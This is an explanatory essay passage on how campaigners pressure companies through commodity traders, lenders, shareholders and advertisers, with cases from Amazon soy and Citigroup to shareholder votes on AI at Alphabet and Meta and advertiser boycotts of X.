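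Trase, a research group that tracks commodity supply chains, estimates that palm oil production destroyed about 320 square kilometres of Indonesian forest a year from 2018 to 2022, 82 percent less than at the peak a decade earlier. The companies' policies probably helped, but the price of palm oil also dropped, and the Indonesian government restricted new plantation permits. Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues found in *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion and lower oil prices* (2022) that a 1 percent fall in the price was associated with about 1 percent less new industrial plantation. Nobody has separated the effect of the traders' policies from these other causes as convincingly as Heilmayr and colleagues did for soy.

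There is better evidence on certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an older scheme run by growers, buyers and environmental groups. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*. Certification reduced yearly forest loss inside plantations by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 percent. It had no effect on fires or on clearing in peatlands. Most plantations had little forest left when they joined, because growers with a lot still to clear had the most to lose from certification. By 2015, certified plantations held less than 1 percent of the forest remaining inside Indonesia's oil palm plantations.

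### What a few buyers could do, and what could undo it

The moratorium avoided this problem because farmers did not choose whether to join. The traders imposed one rule on everyone who wanted to sell to them, and they could do so because their competitors imposed it too. It would be hard to get the same result from thousands of farmers or from a voluntary label.

The same features made the agreement easy to attack. When companies that buy 90 percent of a crop agree to refuse some of it, they look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. They also all did business in Mato Grosso, so a single state law could affect them all. Under the tax clause, traders that kept the promise they had made in 2006 would lose their tax benefits, while the campaigners' threat was no greater than before. Once some traders left, any that stayed would have had to compete against rivals with lower taxes. Because the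 moratorium was voluntary, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, no union or environmental group could take a trader to arbitration for leaving.

Most of the companies that left the moratorium still have their own policies against deforestation. Rausch and colleagues doubt that these can replace it, since soy from cleared land would go to less demanding buyers, and a trader could sell deforestation-free soy to Europe and the rest elsewhere. They propose a successor that keeps the 2008 cutoff and uses a public list of farms with no clearing since then. They oppose moving the cutoff to 2020 to match the European Union's deforestation law, because landowners who have seen one amnesty may clear more forest in the hope of another.

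A successor agreement would depend on buyers in Europe and China pressing the traders, as McDonald's did in 2006, hard enough to outweigh the tax benefits the traders would lose. The soy growers' association of Mato Grosso has already promised to fight any agreement that restores the old restrictions.

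## Pressure through lenders, insurers and shareholders

The Amazon soy traders had power over farmers because they lent them money as well as buying their crops. Campaigners have tried to use finance similarly against mines, pipelines and power stations, which sell nothing to shoppers but need large loans and insurance. They have also worked through shareholders, who can challenge a company's managers from the inside.

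### Citigroup and the Equator Principles

When the Rainforest Action Network began its campaign against Citigroup in 2000, the bank was one of the world's largest lenders to such projects. Like Staples, Citigroup had a brand to protect and could give in fairly cheaply. Its millions of credit card customers could easily move to another bank, and the disputed loans were a small part of its business.

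In April 2003 the network ran television advertisements in which Susan Sarandon and other actors cut up their Citibank cards. Citigroup agreed to negotiate shortly before its annual meeting that month, and the network suspended its protests. In January 2004 the bank announced that it would not finance commercial logging in primary tropical forests. It also promised to restrict loans for projects that damaged critical habitats and to report the greenhouse gas emissions of the power projects it financed. The network then targeted Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, and both had adopted comparable policies by the spring of 2005.

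In June 2003, while the talks were going on, Citigroup and nine other banks launched the Equator Principles, a set of rules for project finance. In project finance, a bank expects its loan to be repaid from the revenue of a single project, such as a dam. The bank rates each project as high, medium or low risk, using standards from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. For riskier projects, the borrower has to assess the environmental and social harm, consult the people affected and agree to a plan for limiting the damage.

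The principles are the kind of common, modest standard that Baron and Diermeier's model predicts. At first they covered only projects costing at least $50 million, and a company could avoid them by taking out a general loan. Banks also judged their own compliance. In early 2004 several banks helped finance the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline, although campaigners had listed more than a hundred ways they thought it broke the rules.

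More than a hundred banks eventually signed, but the four largest American banks, including Citigroup, left in March 2024. The Rainforest Action Network counted more than $300 billion in finance from Citigroup to fossil fuel companies between 2016 and 2022. The 2004 policy never ruled out most of this lending, so the figure does not prove that the bank broke its word. The network had won a real concession on forests but a much weaker one on oil, gas and coal.

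### When a refused loan makes a difference

A lender's refusal hurts a company only if the company cannot get the same money elsewhere on similar terms. Suppose a planned mine would earn 9 percent a year on the money invested, and banks would normally lend at 7 percent. If some banks refuse and the others charge 8 percent, the owner makes less money but still builds the mine. The refusals stop the project only if the rate rises above 9 percent or nobody will lend. An existing mine is harder to stop because the owner has already spent the money to build it and needs only to cover its running costs.

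Another lender is likely to step in when the loan is small, the borrower is easy to assess and many banks compete to make it. Replacing a lender is harder when the loan is so large that several banks have to share it, or when the current lender has spent years learning about the borrower.

The campaign against the Carmichael coal mine in Australia partly succeeded. Campaigners persuaded the country's four largest banks and dozens of insurers and other firms to stay away from the project. Adani, the Indian conglomerate that owned it, originally planned to produce up to 60 million tonnes of coal a year. In 2018 Adani said it would pay for a much smaller mine itself, starting at 10 to 15 million tonnes a year, and it exported the first coal at the end of 2021. The refusals probably helped to shrink the mine, though weak demand for the original project may also have contributed. Few companies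 could have paid for even the smaller mine out of their own funds.

Insurers can in principle block a project more completely than banks. An owner with plenty of cash can do without a loan, but lenders, contractors and regulators often require insurance. In practice, a company may find a less demanding insurer or set aside money to cover its own losses.

*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2023) examined Operation Choke Point, an American government effort to discourage banks from serving businesses such as payday lenders. Banks under pressure cut their lending to these businesses and dropped some as clients. The businesses borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and their performance did not measurably suffer.

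Daniel Green and Boris Vallée of Harvard Business School reached a different result for coal in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*. They scored each bank's promise to stop lending to the industry by its strictness, then compared coal companies by how much they had relied on the stricter banks. Companies whose usual lenders adopted strict policies borrowed less, did not make up the difference elsewhere, and were more likely to close coal-fired power plants.

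The contrast is plausible because Operation Choke Point affected only some banks, and a payday lender needs fairly small loans. Coal companies need large loans, and many of the world's biggest banks were withdrawing from coal during the same years. Green and Vallée's method would overstate the effect if strict banks happened to have the weakest coal companies as clients, but their study is still the best evidence that lenders can change what a polluting industry does. The finding may not extend to oil and gas companies, which are more profitable and have more ways to raise money.

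Like the soy traders, banks therefore have the most influence when they act together, but acting together also makes them easier to attack. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in April 2021, asked its members to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. It grew to more than 140 banks. Republican politicians in the United States accused its members of boycotting energy companies and suggested that they were breaking competition law. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office. The alliance weakened its rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to end it and keep its guidance as a public reference.

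### Why selling shares does little

Many churches, universities and pension funds have sold their shares in companies they object to. The shares pass to other investors, so the sale takes no money from the company, whereas a bank that refuses a loan withholds new money. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, which would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares later.

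Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect could be. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others have to hold more of them, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the whole market, a simplified version of the calculation is

extra return ≈ market premium × d × w/(1−w) × (1−ρ²)

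The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe bonds. The shunned shares make up a fraction d of the market, and the investors who refuse them hold a fraction w of all invested wealth. The remaining investors therefore have to hold extra shunned shares worth d × w/(1−w) of their own wealth. If the correlation ρ between the shunned shares and other shares is close to 1, the shunned shares are a near-perfect substitute for the others, and investors will take more of them for almost no extra return.

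Suppose the market premium is 6 percentage points, the shunned companies are 5 percent of the market, investors with 20 percent of all wealth refuse them, and the correlation is 0.8. The extra return is then 6 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.36, or about 0.03 percentage points. A company that raised £1 billion from new shares would have to earn about £270,000 more a year to satisfy its investors. Even if investors with 80 percent of all wealth refused, the extra return would be only about 0.4 percentage points.

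Using market data, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the effect of actual divestment was too small to change what companies invest in. They also could not detect any changes when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible shares. They advise concerned investors to keep their shares and use their votes.

Supporters of divestment can reply that they never expected to raise a company's cost of capital. When a famous university sells its oil shares, newspapers report it, and the publicity may embarrass the company or encourage politicians to act. Berk and van Binsbergen's model doesn't include these effects, but it implies that divestment, like most boycotts, has to work mainly through reputation.

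### Proposals, private talks and contests for board seats

Shareholders who keep their shares can put pressure on managers in several ways, the most public of which is the shareholder resolution, or proposal. In the United States, *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) explains, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires a company to print shareholders' proposals in the documents for its annual meeting. Under the current rule, someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one, can file a proposal. Most proposals ask for a report or a policy, and the vote is usually advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority.

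In engagement, a large investor privately writes to the company or meets its managers, and may threaten to file a proposal or vote against directors if nothing changes. A contest for board seats is the most forceful method because the vote is binding. The investor nominates its own candidates and tries to persuade other shareholders to elect them instead of the company's. The campaign can cost millions of dollars.

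Private engagement is hard to study because both sides usually keep it confidential. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) is based on the records of one large institutional investor that engaged with 613 American public companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. About 18 percent of its 2,152 separate efforts succeeded. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and could afford the change. On environmental and social issues, it was also more likely when several investors worked together.

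In the year after an engagement began, the company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.1 points after successful engagements and statistically indistinguishable from zero after unsuccessful ones. Boycott announcements, by contrast, tend to lower the target's share price slightly. The companies that gave in to engagement at least do not seem to have harmed their shareholders.

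It is less clear that engagement caused the gains. Well-run companies may be more willing to agree and more likely to do well afterwards. The results also come from a single investor, which chose its own targets and whose staff decided what counted as success. The 18 percent rate therefore cannot show whether private talks work better or worse than boycotts.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known recent contest for board seats was at the American oil company ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, a new investment fund that held about 0.02 percent of the company, worth roughly $40 million, nominated four directors. It argued that ExxonMobil had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. The company had lost more than $22 billion in 2020, so the argument appealed even to shareholders who cared little about the climate. Large public pension funds supported the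 campaign, and the three largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, supported some of its candidates. In May and June 2021, three of the four candidates won seats on the twelve-member board.

In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal excludes the far larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. In 2024 the company completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, an American oil producer, for about $60 billion. ExxonMobil's output rose from 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024. In December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending through 2030 by about a third, to $20 billion.

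ExxonMobil also became more hostile to climate proposals. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a proposal for faster emission cuts, and continued the case even after they withdrew the proposal. The 2021 campaign put new directors on the board, but there is little sign that it moved the company away from oil. Many of the shareholders who voted for those directors wanted better returns, which the company could pursue by producing more oil once prices recovered.

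### The 2026 season

American shareholders are filing fewer proposals. Zepralka and colleagues count about 789 submissions in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) counts 334 proposals that reached a vote in the year to June 2026, down from 391 the year before and 627 the year before that.

Only 13 of the 334 proposals, or 3.9 percent, won a majority. All 13 concerned corporate governance, such as whether every director should stand for election each year. Zepralka and colleagues, writing before the season ended, count 36 out of 425. The two counts evidently cover different sets of proposals, but neither includes a successful environmental proposal.

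Average support depends on how researchers group the proposals. McCarthy and colleagues put it at 11.2 percent for environmental proposals and 9.6 percent for social ones. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) gives 16 and 15 percent, partly because it separates out proposals from conservative critics of environmental and social policies, which averaged only 5 percent. Cooley also finds that environmental proposals averaged 33 percent with a recommendation from ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, and 14 percent without one. Some of that gap is probably because ISS recommended better proposals, which would have won more votes even without its advice.

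The SEC has stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. In November 2025 its staff said they would not answer most requests that season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. In August 2026 they stopped answering any, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026).

SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that exclusions of shareholder proposals had stayed in line with earlier years and that shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. There were important exceptions, however, including Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none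 reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, and that state law and each company's own documents should decide which proposals go to a vote. Without the rule, many companies could presumably refuse to print proposals they disliked, though some may choose to keep printing them. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

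### Votes on AI

Shareholders are filing slightly more proposals about artificial intelligence even as the total number of proposals falls. Zepralka and colleagues count 20 in 2026, 18 in 2025 and 12 in 2024. None of the 2026 proposals that had been voted on when they wrote had won a majority, and median support was about 10 percent. Most asked for a report on how a company uses or oversees AI. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

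The vote results at Alphabet and Meta understate support among most of their investors, because both companies have dual-class shares. The founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one or none. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which draws on the company's SEC filings, puts the special shares, called Class B, at 6.9 percent of the company's shares but 58.9 percent of the possible votes. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone control 52.7 percent of the votes.

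A simple correction shows how everyone else voted. If insiders cast a fraction v of the votes and all of them oppose a proposal, the reported support S comes entirely from other shareholders, who cast the remaining 1−v. Support among those shareholders is therefore

S/(1−v)

At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each shareholder proposal. Class B shares carried 8.36 billion votes, equal to about 67.6 percent of that total. A proposal on the oversight of data used to train AI won 12.2 percent of the vote. If Class B holders cast all their votes against it, it won about 38 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders.

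The 58.9 percent figure understates v because many ordinary shareholders did not vote, which raised the insiders' share of the votes cast. The correction assumes that every Class B holder opposed the proposal. Counting only Page and Brin, who certainly opposed it, lowers v to about 0.60 and the estimate to 31 percent.

The formula also gives the largest share of the vote that outside shareholders could win. With v at 0.676, a proposal that every Class B holder opposed could win at most 32.4 percent, even if all other votes were in favour. A proposal to give each share one vote failed with 31.1 percent, which means that about 96 percent of the other votes were in favour.

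The table gives the main results of shareholder votes on AI. The Meta estimates come from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, which subtracts founder Mark Zuckerberg's votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no special class of founders' shares, so their results don't need this correction.

| Company and meeting | Subject of proposal | Reported support | Estimated support without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 38% |
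| Alphabet, 2026 | Misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 18.4% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | – |
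| Microsoft, 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | – |

Dual-class shares hide a good deal of support for these AI proposals, but each would have failed even without the insiders' votes. Most investors seem willing to let boards decide how to oversee AI. None of the proposals asked a company to stop developing more powerful models, which would be far more expensive and would presumably have won less support.

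Investors are more likely to support proposals about harm by particular customers. Microsoft (2025) reported 27.5 percent support for a proposal about its data centres in countries with poor human rights records, and 26.3 percent for one about whether its checks prevent customers from misusing its technology. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says the second proposal will return at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. The proposal's filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before. One of them, a Catholic congregation, says a similar proposal at the data analytics company Palantir won 56 percent of the votes of investors who were not insiders.

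A failed proposal may still have an effect, like the losing resolution on McDonald's foam cups. In October 2025 Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance, which it later cited as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with influencing the company. But Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote and may have had other reasons for doing so.

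Campaigners also cannot resubmit a proposal indefinitely if it wins little support. Under the current rule, a company may exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in the past five years if it won less than 15 percent of the vote the second time. The proposal on AI data at Alphabet won about 12 percent in both 2025 and 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as eligible to return in 2027, but on these figures Alphabet could exclude it.

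### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all other shareholders on proposals about it. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give outside shareholders even less power.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83 each and that they opened at $111.50.

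Buyers of those shares have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, describes two special shares with no claim on its profits:

- One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.
- The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

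Public shareholders, including the co-founders through their ordinary shares, hold the other 49.9 percent of the votes. If all those votes supported a proposal that the co-founders opposed, it would still lose by 50.1 to 49.9. If only half of them were cast, all in favor, the proposal would receive just 33 percent of the total vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that large business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold a class of shares that has no vote except where the law requires one. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public vote, so outside shareholders could then affect the result.

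Anthropic has also been public too briefly for most shareholder proposals. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading could not file a proposal under the current rule until November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. Newly listed companies rarely receive proposals. Cooley found 26 companies that had gone public since 2016 and received a proposal in 2026, none of which had listed after 2021.

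The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Microsoft's shareholders can therefore ask questions about OpenAI, but only through Microsoft, which does not appoint OpenAI's board.

In June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted the paperwork for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Rule 14a-8 does not apply to a company that has not registered its shares with the SEC. While OpenAI stays private, the investors with the most influence over it are those deciding whether to supply the large sums it still needs.

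## Pressure on social media platforms through advertisers

People who use YouTube, Facebook or X mostly pay nothing, so they have no purchases to withhold. They could close their accounts, but they would lose touch with the people who stay. The platforms earn most of their money from advertisers. Twitter, now X, earned $4.51 billion from advertising in 2021 and about half a billion from licensing, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*. Campaigners who object to what a platform publishes therefore treat its advertisers as secondary targets.

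Pressuring advertisers takes little money. Sleeping Giants, an activist group that started in late 2016, asked supporters to take screenshots of advertisements on the far-right news site Breitbart and send them publicly to the advertisers. Many companies did not know their advertisements appeared there, because automated systems choose where most online advertisements run. Dropping one website cost them almost nothing, since they could reach the same people elsewhere.

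### What makes a withdrawal hurt

Platforms usually sell advertising space by auction, which protects them from small boycotts. Suppose three companies bid £10, £9 and £8 for a space, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, £9. If the top bidder joins a boycott, the next company wins and pays £8, so the platform loses only £1. But if the two highest bidders leave, the third has no competition and pays only the platform's minimum price. Losses therefore stay small while many other bidders remain, but grow quickly once there are few.

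The strength of this pressure also depends on who the advertisers are. A small online shop wants measurable clicks and sales, and it may have no good substitute for Facebook. A large consumer brand wants people to remember it fondly, so it cares more about what appears next to its advertisement, and it can buy television time instead. Twitter said in early 2021 that about 85 percent of its advertising revenue came from brand advertising.

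A rough estimate of the loss in one quarter is

share of revenue from companies that leave × fraction of the quarter they stay away × fraction of their spending that nobody replaces

Facebook told investors that its 100 largest advertisers provided 16 percent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2020. If all of them had left for one month and other bidders had replaced half their spending, Facebook would have lost about 2.7 percent of a quarter's revenue. The research firm Pathmatics estimated that the 100 biggest-spending brands provided only about 6 percent of Facebook's revenue in 2019, which would make the loss smaller.

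### YouTube, Facebook and Twitter

In February 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known companies were running on extremist videos, whose makers could earn a share of the revenue. The British government and the *Guardian* suspended their YouTube advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon, Johnson & Johnson and Walmart soon followed. About 250 brands did so in total, according to press reports. Analysts at Nomura Instinet thought Google could lose $750 million in 2017, about 9 percent of YouTube's advertising revenue that year but less than 1 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

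Google apologised within days and gave advertisers more control over where their advertisements ran. In April 2017 YouTube stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It also promised to have more than 10,000 people at Google working on harmful content during 2018. Procter & Gamble resumed advertising on YouTube in April 2018, but on fewer than 10,000 channels, down from about three million. YouTube's advertising revenue rose 37 percent in 2018. Small video makers who had done nothing wrong bore much of the cost of the changes because they lost their advertising income.

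In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign against Facebook. They asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July and made ten demands, most of them about hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 companies joined, out of more than nine million advertisers on Facebook. When Unilever announced on 26 June that it would stop advertising on Facebook in the United States, Facebook's shares fell 8 percent in a day, far more than the average fall of about half a percent that King found for boycotts. The shares recovered in under two weeks.

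Facebook's revenue for July to September 2020 was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, after growth of 11 percent in the previous quarter. Any loss from the boycott was too small to see in these figures, though the pandemic was also pushing shoppers and advertisers online, which may have hidden it. According to *The Information*, Mark Zuckerberg had told staff that Facebook would not change its policies over "a threat to a small percent of our revenue."

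Facebook began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, widened its ban on hateful advertisements, agreed to an outside audit of its controls for advertisers and created a senior civil rights post. In October it banned Holocaust denial, which the Anti-Defamation League had sought for years. The boycott probably contributed to these changes, but Facebook's employees had also protested in June, a presidential election was coming, and a civil rights audit begun in 2018 had just criticised the company.

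Twitter's advertisers began leaving after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. More than 40 advocacy groups wrote to its 20 largest advertisers, asking them to stop spending if Musk weakened the platform's moderation. Musk then dismissed many of the staff who handled harmful content, restored suspended accounts and dropped the policy against misinformation about Covid-19. Pathmatics estimated that 625 of the platform's 1,000 largest advertisers had stopped advertising there by January 2023. A second group, including Apple, Disney and IBM, left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog group Media Matters published pictures of advertisements beside pro-Nazi content.

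X's loss of advertising revenue is now on public record because the platform belongs to SpaceX, which went public in 2026. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026) reports that advertising revenue fell from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026. Techdirt is openly hostile to Musk, but the figures come from company filings.

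| Case | Who withdrew | Advertising revenue afterwards | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2017 | About 250 brands | Up 37% in 2018 | More control over placement; fewer channels eligible for advertisements |
| Facebook, July 2020 | More than 1,000 companies | No visible fall; total revenue up 22% in the next quarter reported | Labels, an audit, a civil rights post, some wider bans |
| Twitter/X, from October 2022 | 625 of the 1,000 largest advertisers by January 2023 | Down about two-thirds by mid-2026 | Weaker moderation; more control over placement |

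The boycott caused only part of X's loss. Musk's changes to the service, an advertising slowdown in late 2022 and competition from TikTok probably also contributed. Some advertisers left because they disliked the new surroundings for their ads and would have left without a campaign.

Few advertisers seem to have returned to X in full. Its advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025, to $1.8 billion by Social Media Today's count, still 60 percent below its 2021 level. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $710 million, down from $870 million a year earlier, a fall SpaceX blames on a change of advertising system. The second-quarter fall was $59 million on Techdirt's figures, while MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) puts it at $83 million.

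### Why the company that lost most conceded least

X lost so much partly because it refused to make concessions to advertisers. YouTube and Facebook made some early, and most of their advertisers came back. A comparison of final losses therefore reflects both the pressure on each company and how it responded.

The demands also differed in how hard they were to meet. YouTube's advertisers mainly wanted their ads kept off certain videos, and YouTube could arrange that without changing what most people watched. X also gave companies tools to avoid particular words and accounts, hired Linda Yaccarino from the television industry to win them back, and in July 2024 rejoined the advertisers' alliance it was about to sue. But it would not restore the old moderation rules. Musk had bought Twitter largely to loosen them, so for him the cost of conceding, c in Egorov and Harstad's model of a boycott,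 was very high.

Musk could also wait out a boycott because X's shares were no longer publicly traded after October 2022. His AI company xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a shrinking advertising business became a small part of a much larger company. Zuckerberg controlled Facebook's shareholder votes just as firmly, but Facebook's shares were publicly traded and it paid many employees partly in shares.

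Finally, it was unclear what X (formerly Twitter) would have gained by giving in. Stop Hate for Profit lasted a month and had organisers who could negotiate, but the advertisers who left Twitter had decided separately, and nobody could promise that they would all return if the rules changed. Advertisers that have already left have little more to threaten, so their main leverage is an offer to return, which X had reason to doubt.

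### Better moderation, or fewer things that brands dislike?

Advertisers' desire to avoid embarrassment differs from a desire to reduce harm. Leonardo Madio and Martin Quinn examine this difference in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, a formal model of a platform funded by advertising. Some content on the platform is "unsafe", meaning that it could damage the reputation of a company advertising near it. Removing this content makes advertisers willing to pay more, but moderation costs money and may drive away users who like the content. The platform chooses the level of moderation that brings the most profit.

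Suppose removing a category of posts drives away 4 percent of a platform's users, but advertisers who care what appears near their ads will then pay 6 percent more to reach each remaining user. If every advertiser cares, revenue rises by about 1.8 percent (0.96 × 1.06). If only half the spending comes from such advertisers, the average price rises by 3 percent and revenue falls by about 1.1 percent. The platform profits from removing the posts only if these advertisers provide at least about 70 percent of its revenue. The percentages are invented, but the example may help explain why Twitter, which got a large share of its revenue from brand advertising, had more to gain from moderation than Facebook did.

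In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform can moderate too little or too much for society's good. It tends to moderate too little when users and advertisers have similar attitudes to unsafe content, and too much when advertisers object to content that users value. Stronger pressure from advertisers improves moderation when there is too little of it and worsens it when there is already too much.

An experiment supports the model's assumption about how users respond. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, but they also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A platform that removes toxic posts therefore loses some revenue unless advertisers pay enough extra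 to make up for it.

Whether advertisers should pay extra to stay off misinformation websites depends on how their customers react. Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues tested this in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024). About 4,000 Americans chose a gift card they had a chance to win, and some then learned that the company they had picked had advertised on misinformation websites. Participants could then change their choice. The information made people about 13 percentage points more likely to switch to another company.

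That is a large effect for a single piece of information, but the researchers showed it to people as they were choosing. Shoppers rarely know where a company advertises, and many would not remember by the time they reached the shop. The experiment also concerned websites, not social media. Its results suggest that companies have more to fear from a campaigner who publicises the placement than from the placement itself. Managers may also not know where their advertisements appear. In a survey of 442 business decision-makers for the same study, only about a fifth thought their company's advertisements appeared on misinformation sites, but most of the companies the researchers could check did have advertisements there.

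The tools that platforms build for worried advertisers can be crude. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup found that Google blocked advertisers from using the phrase "Black Lives Matter" to find YouTube videos to advertise on, but allowed "White Lives Matter". A word filter cannot distinguish a racist video from a report about racism, so journalists and people who make videos about race, war or sexuality can lose income without breaking any rule.

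Removing advertisements may have little effect on the creators campaigners target. Yiqing Hua and colleagues, in *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022), studied how popular channels earn money outside YouTube's advertising programme, for example through donations and merchandise. Channels associated with the far right and the "manosphere", a set of anti-feminist communities, used these methods more often and in greater variety than comparable channels. YouTube had stopped some of their advertising income, but their videos could stay up and keep earning money in other ways.

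X is the only one of the three cases in which moderation clearly weakened, and the loss of advertising did not reverse the change. *X under Musk's leadership* (Daniel Hickey and colleagues, 2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 percent higher in the months after the purchase than before it. The data end in mid-2023, so they cannot show whether the rate has changed since. Overall, there is stronger evidence that advertisers can get their own advertisements moved than that they can get a platform to remove harmful content.

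### X sues the advertisers

Large advertisers had worked together on these problems since 2019, when the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association in Brussels, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content and a "brand safety floor", a list of material that no advertisement should support. In September 2020, two months after the Facebook boycott, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to work with its definitions. The WFA says members were free to ignore the standards.

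In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising companies to cut off the income of platforms and news outlets that GARM disliked. On 6 August X sued the WFA and several of its members in Texas, alleging that a "massive advertiser boycott" had cost it billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk declares ‘war’ on advertisers with fresh lawsuit alleging ‘massive boycott’* (2024). X claimed that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in late 2022 and that dozens more had cut their spending. It later added other companies as defendants, including Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

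The WFA closed GARM on 9 August 2024, three days after X filed the suit. It said the accusations had drained the finances of the alliance, which had only two full-time employees. Media Matters, which X had sued separately over its 2023 report, laid off staff in May 2024 and also blamed its legal battles.

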